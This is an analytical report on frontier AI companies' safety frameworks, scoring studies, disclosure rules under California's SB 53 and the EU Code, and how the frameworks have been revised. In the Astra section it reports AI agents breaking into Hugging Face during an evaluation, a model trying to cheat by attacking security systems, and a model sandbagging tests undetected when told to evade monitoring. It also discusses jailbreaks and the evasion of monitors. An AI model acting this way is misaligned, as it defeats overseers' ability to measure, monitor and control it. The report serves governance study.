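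Critical safeguards also apply during development. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after a cyber evaluation in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that new monitoring is compulsory for the most capable training runs and increased their computing needs by about 20%.

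Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested protections against misuse and against misbehaviour by the model itself. To test for misuse, it tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added further filters around the model. To test for misbehaviour, testers set very hard tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

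OpenAI then announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released Astra on 3 September. The same day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary alignment tests.

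The threshold probably affected what OpenAI did, but the Hugging Face break-in happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The framework was much less help in deciding when the safeguards were good enough. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but it set no minimum refusal rate, so 91.5% was neither a pass nor a fail. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. The company therefore had to work out much of what Critical required after building the model. In its two September posts, it did not name the people who approved the release or estimate how much risk remained.

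### Five current frameworks compared

The table covers the versions that the Future of Life Institute listed as current in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second document written to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and has since begun to rewrite it.

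| Company and main document | Risk domains | Thresholds | Safeguards and security | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026), with its compliance framework (March 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control | Two tiers in each domain of the compliance framework, described in words | Existing protections kept for known weapons and extended for new ones; more research and reporting on sabotage | A Responsible Scaling Officer has a central role; outsiders review compliance and risk reports |
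| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical, mostly in words | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical levels for severe harm, tracked levels for lesser harm | A recommended security level for each critical threshold; a written safety argument before release | An internal governance body that reviewers found unclear |
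| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Cyber; chemistry and biology; loss of control | Moderate, High and Critical; test scores for some cyber risks | Refusals, filters, rate limits and restricted release | No board power over deployment |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control | Numerical limits on certain tests | Safety training and filters, with no link to the thresholds | Nobody named |

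The companies set very different thresholds for harm. Anthropic's compliance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to what California law defines as catastrophic. xAI uses "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". OpenAI uses "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California law but fall well below the level of harm OpenAI designed its main framework to prevent.

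Some frameworks make a company's duties depend on what other developers do. Meta can classify a model as Critical if its release would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might not qualify if a rival already sells one that can do the same thing. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in light of risks from other companies' models, but it must say so publicly, must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its own safeguards more protective than theirs. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

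Anthropic also separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers give "a strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Its own commitments are less ambitious. For a model with opportunities for serious sabotage, it promises mainly to explore the model's behaviour and publish more about it.

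Google DeepMind is clearer than the others about protecting weights. It uses security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, with higher levels meant to stop more capable attackers. It recommends level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it. But it adopts only RAND's "security goals and principles", not the specific measures RAND lists under each level.

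Numerical thresholds do not necessarily make a framework stricter. xAI sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risk and for loss of control, but doesn't link them to particular safeguards. If the risk is "material and unjustifiable", the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta uses test scores for some cyber risks. A model that does poorly on a simple set of challenges counts as moderate risk or lower, and one that does better goes on to harder tests. Meta discloses no such scores for chemical and biological risks.

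### The December 2025 scores

Stelling and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They read the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their promise at Seoul to publish one, and marked each against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a model of risk management by Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total:

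- risk identification, or how the company finds and studies possible harms;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk;
- risk treatment, or its safeguards, security and monitoring;
- risk governance, or who decides, who checks and what the company discloses.

Under each heading, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One criterion was whether the company describes the most risk it will accept in each domain. Meta scored 75% because it described the catastrophes it must prevent, while Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the scores and two others checked them, and they published their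 reasons for all 780 scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company scored above 50% under any of the four headings. None set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model. Companies were also very weak on finding risks they had not already listed and on showing that an advanced model would stay under control.

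Stelling and colleagues then calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, where the median was 20%, but only 39% on analysis and evaluation, where the median was 17%. This suggests that many companies could improve their governance by copying their rivals, but that nobody yet has a good method for measuring the risks.

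The 54% figure is good evidence that each practice is possible, since at least one company has committed to it. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all, because some may be expensive or suit only certain kinds of business. Even a company that adopted them all would fall well short of the standard that Stelling and colleagues borrowed from older industries. They describe that standard as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

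### What a score can measure

A score measures how fully a company's document, taken at face value, describes good risk management. A careful company that publishes little may therefore score lower than one that publishes detailed promises and breaks them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

The study also gives credit for having a process, even a poor one. A company can earn marks for a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for an outside auditor who lacks the skill to do the job.

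The marking depends on judgement, so a small difference such as Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is not a reason to think one framework is better than the other. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check their reasons, but G42 had an obvious advantage because it knew what SaferAI values.

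Anthropic's score is also out of date. It applies to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

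For frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence but left the grading to its own panel.

| Company | SaferAI score, December 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not included |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% each | Not included |
| xAI | 16% | D |
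| NVIDIA | 16% | Not included |
| Magic, Naver, Cohere | 11%, 10%, 8% | Not included |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No framework | F |

The panel praised Anthropic for detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat modelling, but one reviewer thought its retreat from earlier promises had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers wanted more numerical thresholds and real independent oversight. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company names nobody to act on them.

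Stelling and colleagues score Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the index ranks Google DeepMind higher. Meta gained its lead by making more explicit promises about threat modelling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind used more optional wording. Both companies issued new frameworks in April 2026, so the index's panel graded different documents from the ones Stelling and colleagues scored. The panel could also give extra weight to strengths such as Google DeepMind's security levels, which a fixed checklist does not allow.

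The letter grades and the percentages cannot be converted into each other, though the grades may look more generous. The panel also graded companies with no framework, and gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a little credit for having safety teams.

Both assessments found the same main weaknesses: few numerical thresholds, little independent checking and unclear authority. They share indicators and some evidence, so their agreement is only partly independent. But the panel reached its own judgements on newer documents, so the problems have probably persisted through the latest round of updates.

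A good framework grade is also weak evidence that a company is prepared for much more powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ for that preparation in the same index.

### Vague promises and early precision

The main criticism of the frameworks is that their promises are too vague for outsiders to test. Several companies, for example, set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help is meaningful. Suppose a trial finds that novices do 15% better at a laboratory task when they use a model. The company could decide that this is meaningful and add safeguards, or decide that it isn't and release the model. Nobody could show that either choice broke the framework. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current documents may work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold the company to account.

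The usual reply is that the science is too young for precise rules. Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving room for discretion "may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty". Astra shows why, because if OpenAI had written an ExploitBench score into its framework, it would have tied its decision to a test it no longer trusted by the summer of 2026. A company in that position must either keep using a bad test or change its framework and be accused of lowering its standards.

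This is a good reason not to fix one test for years, but a company can still choose a test and a pass mark for each new model before it sees the results. For its stronger safeguards, the old version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a model was operating within acceptable risk.

The reply also has little to do with governance, because a company does not need better science to state who can stop a release or how often it will test. Naver has published a testing schedule, and G42 has promised an outside audit every year. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, though they could make that promise now.

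## What goes to the public and what goes only to regulators

A safety framework describes how a company will test its models but doesn't include the results, which the company reports to the public and regulators in separate documents. In California, it publishes a transparency report when it releases a model, and it sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it gives officials a much fuller report on each model and may publish only a summary, or nothing.

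### The public report at release

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product label. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things, according to the text in AGORA:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
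- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

The company can put all of this in the system card it would probably publish anyway. The law encourages but does not require companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

The word "summaries" is loose enough that one company could publish fifty pages of results and another could write a sentence on each assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by California legislative staff, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required large developers to publish the results rather than summaries of them. They would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether those testers were independent, and what limits the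 company had placed on what they could tell the public or the government. If the release posed a catastrophic risk, the company would have had to explain why it went ahead.

Under the final law, a reader may learn that an outside laboratory tested the model without learning that the laboratory had only two days, or that its contract barred it from publishing its findings. Outside testing does not by itself trigger a report, because SB 53 does not count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment.

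### Confidential summaries of internal use

The transparency report comes too late to cover the months when only the developer's staff use a model. SB 53 therefore requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to the office in writing. Developers file them through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

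Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. Every year from 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised report on safety incidents, but SB 53 requires no similar report on internal use. New York's amended RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

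The July draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use on their websites, following a schedule set out in their safety protocols. By September, legislators had replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries. A second analysis with the same title, again by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the change among several made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it.

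The final law keeps companies' internal-use reports entirely from the public, which protecting trade secrets did not require. The July draft already let companies redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, so they could have removed the sensitive passages and published the rest. The final law also gives officials less than the draft would have given the public, because Cal OES receives a summary of each assessment, while the draft called for the assessment itself.

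### What the EU's AI Office receives

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to giving officials far more information than they give the public. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Under Measure 7.7, it provides a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and it can redact this report only where national security law requires it.

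In a Model Report, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what would make the justification fail. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods and scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check whether answers the company scored as harmless really were. The report also covers how the company uses the model internally, what its safeguards cannot do, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

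If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version immediately, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that materially change the wider risks. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. It also keeps more detailed records, including a description of the model's architecture, which the AI Office can request.

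The public receives much less than regulators do. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published summary of a Model Report needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and a company can skip the summary if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. Measure 10.2 doesn't specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the company presumably makes the first judgement.

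| Document | Main readers | Contents | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California framework | Anyone | The company's general approach to severe risks | Already public, with updates |
| California transparency report | Anyone | Basic facts about the model; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments and results | By release |
| California internal-use summary | Cal OES staff who need to know | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
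| EU framework | AI Office | The full document | Within five business days of approval |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | Reasons for proceeding, all relevant results, samples, safeguards, plans | By release, or up to 15 business days later with permission |
| EU public summaries | Anyone | High-level descriptions | Only if necessary; no deadline |

### What companies may remove

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. For example, it might write that it removed two paragraphs about its biological filters because the details would help people get around the filters. It must keep the unredacted text for five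 years.

Under SB 53, a company decides what to redact without needing prior approval, and it does not have to send the full version to Cal OES. A redaction in a California transparency report therefore normally keeps the information from officials as well as the public, although the company must retain it for five years, so it is available for a later investigation. In the EU, a company can remove sensitive commercial details from a public summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. Measure 10.2 does not require the company to mark what it removed, but the AI Office has the original.

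The duty to explain redactions has a larger gap. It applies when a company removes information from a document, but a large developer only has to publish summaries. If the company never includes an awkward result in its summary, it has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to explain. The main protection against this is SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

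### Testing the case for secrecy

Companies worry that disclosure will help rivals and attackers, but these concerns apply to some kinds of information much more than others. Charnock and colleagues offer a useful way to separate these kinds in their proposal for what developers should disclose about internally deployed models. They use this term for models whose work shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. Customers may also have access to these models. Charnock and colleagues argue that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about them, so the proposal could also help determine what goes into the quarterly summaries.

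**Capabilities.** Developers would disclose how their internal models relate to the ones they sell, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's computing power for running models goes to internal models. Outsiders could then see if a company's internal models were becoming far more capable than its public ones. But rivals would also learn about a new training run long before release, and they might speed up their own internal research if they saw a company suddenly shift computing power towards it.

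The trade-secret argument is fairly strong here, and so is the worry about a race, which concerns the public interest as well as profit. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and publishing only rough figures for computing power. A delay protects the commercial secret but makes the warning less useful to everyone except the regulator. The case for secrecy is weaker for benchmark scores. Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cyber ability, before releasing it.

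**Usage.** This category covers the tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the company's training systems human experts review. If models rewrite the code that trains their successors and nobody checks most of the changes, a mistake or sabotage could spread widely before anyone notices.

A detailed account of where models fit into training could help a rival copy the company's methods, but a rival would learn very little from the share of changes that a human reviews. Companies may be more concerned that a low number would look bad, and Charnock and colleagues admit that high-level summaries cannot fully solve that problem. However, SB 53 does not include embarrassment among its grounds for redaction, and outsiders should probably know a number that would embarrass the company.

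**Safety mitigations.** Developers would describe their safeguards, how hard they have tried to break them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour. The danger of helping attackers is most serious here, because a description of exactly what a monitoring system looks for would help a criminal avoid it and might help a misaligned model do the same.

Charnock and colleagues therefore separate alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. They favour a general public account of the safeguards and a detailed private one, but a company can usually describe its alignment training without exposing a weakness. Their examples support this division, because in each case the benefit came from giving skilled people private access. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring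 and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found weaknesses in classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. These examples do little to show that companies should publish the same details.

**Governance.** The last category includes which uses the company forbids, who has access to the models, which worrying behaviours it monitors for, and how it will respond to them. Very little of this would help an attacker or a competitor, apart from details such as which employees have access.

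The better argument for secrecy is that a company may examine itself less closely if it has to publish its findings. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company could point to a rival's weaker rules to excuse its own. Confidential reviews can make staff more candid, which is a good reason to keep investigation notes private, but not the rules themselves, since the company wrote those knowing it would have to follow them.

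If companies will not disclose everything on the list, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours they monitor and their planned responses, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of training changes that experts review. They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Regular reports would cover work that a system card might miss because it did not contribute to a particular release.

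Charnock and colleagues do not estimate what this would cost companies, though they expect most of the work to come at the start. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their statements create a written record. That seems optimistic, because a record discourages misleading statements only if someone can later find out what the company left out.

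### Results before and after safeguards

A test result can also mislead readers who do not know which version of the model the company tested. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies need to test two versions. The pre-mitigation version, often called "helpful-only", does not refuse any request. Its results suggest how much harm someone could do by stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. The post-mitigation version is the one customers use, and its results show how well the safeguards work.

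If the first version is dangerous but the second reliably refuses harmful requests, the company may be able to sell access through its own servers, but it must protect the weights and should not let people download them. If the first version is harmless but the second refuses few harmful requests, the current model may be safe to release, but the company's safeguards may fail on a more capable successor. Readers need both sets of results to draw these conclusions.

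Bowen and colleagues illustrated the point with four models from 2024. They estimated what the models knew using about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, which the models almost never refused. They then asked 39 open-ended questions that a filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but o1 answered only 10% to 15% of the unsafe questions, while GPT-4o answered about half. A report on their knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

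This was a small demonstration on models that are now old. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the companies' unrestricted versions, and they do not present the results as verdicts on the models. But the distinction between restricted and unrestricted versions applies to any model. Bowen and colleagues praise OpenAI's system card for o1, which compared the two in detail on tasks related to CBRN weapons.

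Some people object that one good result is enough. If a company shows that the unrestricted model cannot do serious harm, it need not show that the safeguards work, and if the safeguards are reliable, the model's underlying ability matters less. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to release a particular model, but Bowen and colleagues reply that governments also need to plan for stolen models and for the next generation of models. Their reply is strongest when the unrestricted model is dangerous, because nobody can test every possible attack on its safeguards, and less urgent when the model is plainly harmless.

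A second objection is that building an unrestricted version solely for testing creates something worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can restrict access to it. The added risk is probably modest for a company that already keeps such a version for its own tests, but it is a reason to require strong security alongside testing.

Bowen and colleagues would let companies publish only whether a model had crossed each threshold, provided they gave the full methods and results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. The EU Code comes close to the confidential part of this plan. It requires a Model Report to compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks when testers draw out everything the model can do. SB 53 requires a summary of results but does not mention this comparison.

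### One result in every channel

Alder, the imaginary large developer, is about to release a new model, which this time it will also sell in the EU under the Code. It has asked novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles part of making a pathogen. They complete 20% of the steps with only a web search, 50% with the unrestricted model, and 22% with the release version. Then a tester finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and novices who use it complete 45%.

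Alder's public framework contains none of these numbers. It says that the company adds safeguards when a model gives novices meaningful help in biology, and that the company tests for this in trials with novices.

In its California transparency report, Alder could write that the model reached its biological threshold and that, with safeguards, novices using it did little better than with a web search. Both statements are true, but they are misleading without the 45% figure. Omitting it might break the ban on misleading statements, though the ban could be enforced only if someone discovered the omission. Alder could instead publish all four numbers, redact only the wording of the jailbreak, and note that it did so for public safety. Customers would learn from the 45% figure that the safeguards can fail. Attackers would learn that a jailbreak exists, which they would assume anyway, but not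 how to use one.

Cal OES might hear about the model before release. If Alder's staff had used the unrestricted version for four months, Alder would probably have filed at least one summary by then. That summary covers risks from internal use, so it might discuss an employee misusing the model or a thief taking the weights, but Alder would have no clear duty to include the trial of the release version.

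The AI Office would receive all four numbers, including the 45%, in the Model Report, along with the method, the random samples and Alder's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Any European summary Alder published could describe the result in a sentence. California officials might see the 45% only if Alder chose to publish it or an investigator asked for it.

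## How frameworks are changed after publication

A developer can change its safety framework at any time without permission, though California and the EU require it to explain significant changes. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known promise, to stop training if it could not make a model safe enough. Six months later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework.

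### The duty to explain a change

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with frameworks, requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly replace the file on its website.

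SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. A company could say that it lowered a safeguard because its competitors had lowered theirs, and no official would have to approve that reason.

The 30 days could also matter when a developer releases a model. Suppose Alder, the imaginary large developer, decides on 1 March to drop a promised outside test for biological risk. It releases a model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. For three weeks after the release, customers would be reading a promise that Alder had abandoned. Alder might be breaking the law during those weeks, because SB 53 also requires it to comply with its framework, but the statute doesn't specify whether an unpublished change counts.

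Measure 1.3 of the EU Code of Practice is stricter than California's rules. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what the company changed and why. Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. They must list any breaches of the framework, explain why they happened, and plan how to prevent more. California's annual review does not include this step, so a company could review its framework without checking whether staff had followed it.

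The Code also calls for a framework to be state of the art, which gives the AI Office grounds to object to a weaker version. SB 53 has no such minimum. But California's justification is public, while the European changelog goes to officials and may never be published.

### What counts as material

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "material". A framework must describe what triggers an update, but it doesn't have to explain which updates the company would treat as material. Many real changes fall between correcting a typing error, which clearly isn't material, and removing a promise to pause, which clearly is.

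In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. The edit was only a few words long, but its effect on risk was probably material. Anthropic was about to apply the standard to a new model for the first time, and an employee with access to the model's weights is one of the more likely people to steal them.

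A court might borrow the test from American securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. But SB 53 does not specify whose judgment would replace the investor's, and a customer, a biosecurity expert and a state official could reasonably disagree about whether the change to the insider rule was important.

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two documents, and it is also unclear whether the duty covers both or only the one written for legal compliance. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. If only the compliance documents count under SB 53, either company could weaken its better-known policy without having to publish a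 justification. However, the statute defines a framework broadly enough that a regulator could argue that both documents count.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 summarised it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with company plans, recommendations for the industry, and regular reports.

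| Matter | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy it | Anthropic may go ahead if it has no significant lead over competitors |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, while acknowledging the overall risk | An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors |
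| Future safeguards | Required once a model reaches a capability threshold | Goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, with progress reports |
| Evidence for the public | Reports linked to thresholds | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |

The condition about a significant lead attracted the most attention. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The old pledge was not absolute, since Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might relax its requirements if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But Anthropic would have had to invoke that exception, whereas under version 3.0 its position relative to other developers helps determine whether it has to pause.

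Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement that the original policy had worked in some ways, pushing the company to build stronger safeguards and leading other developers to adopt similar policies. But the company said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did little to persuade governments and rivals that the danger was real. It added that governments had acted slowly, and that some safeguards for more advanced models, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

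Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pledge was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. The company also considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

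The argument about competition is plausible when several companies are close in capability. If Anthropic stopped for six months and two rivals released equally dangerous models, the public might be no safer. The argument is weaker for risks that come from Anthropic's own copy of a model. A thief who steals the weights, or a model that escapes Anthropic's control, can do harm whatever rivals are doing. A pause could also give governments a stronger reason to act than a report would.

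The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check. Developers keep their most advanced internal models secret, so Anthropic has to estimate how far ahead it is, and it earns more if it concludes that the race is close. A threshold set in advance can also stop a gradual increase in risk in which each new model seems only slightly riskier than the last. Regular Risk Reports could document each increase without preventing the next.

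GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives a cautiously favourable assessment in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It values the roadmap and the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, although both rely largely on the company's own reporting. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute reviewer who thought Anthropic had undermined frameworks across the industry evidently believed that this harm had already occurred.

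GovAI is right that openly abandoning a commitment is better than secretly breaking it. But Anthropic could have kept an unconditional commitment to pause if its security was poor, where a rival's behaviour matters least, and made only the rest of the pledge depend on competition. Dropping the commitment before it became hard to keep also gave outsiders less reason to rely on Anthropic's new ones.

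Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. Each document includes a changelog going back to 2023. Without it, an auditor checking a decision made in March would struggle to work out which rules applied.

### OpenAI's clause on rival developers

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have made the world more dangerous, so strict safeguards on its own model would prevent less harm.

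OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

The last condition is better than nothing, but it makes the least careful developer the reference point. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get dangerous biological help, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that this added little to the overall risk, which would be easier if criminals could already use the rival's model. A third company with the same clause could make the same argument. Each reduction might seem to add little risk, even if together they gave criminals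 several more models to try.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Under the framework, its Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly each time, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

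The April 2025 version also changed the general rule for releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had set the limit at "medium" risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a highly capable model if its protections were good enough. Fortune (2025) described this limit more simply, as a promise not to release any model above "medium risk". The new rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which keeps the basic idea but removes the rating. OpenAI explained that it had dropped the "low" and "medium" labels because they played no part in its decisions.

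Experts disagreed about OpenAI's revised framework. According to Fortune, some praised its clearer categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also found the structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

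### The revision after Hugging Face

In the same framework, OpenAI said it expected to publish a further update before any of its models reached Critical. It would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra had possibly reached Critical, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

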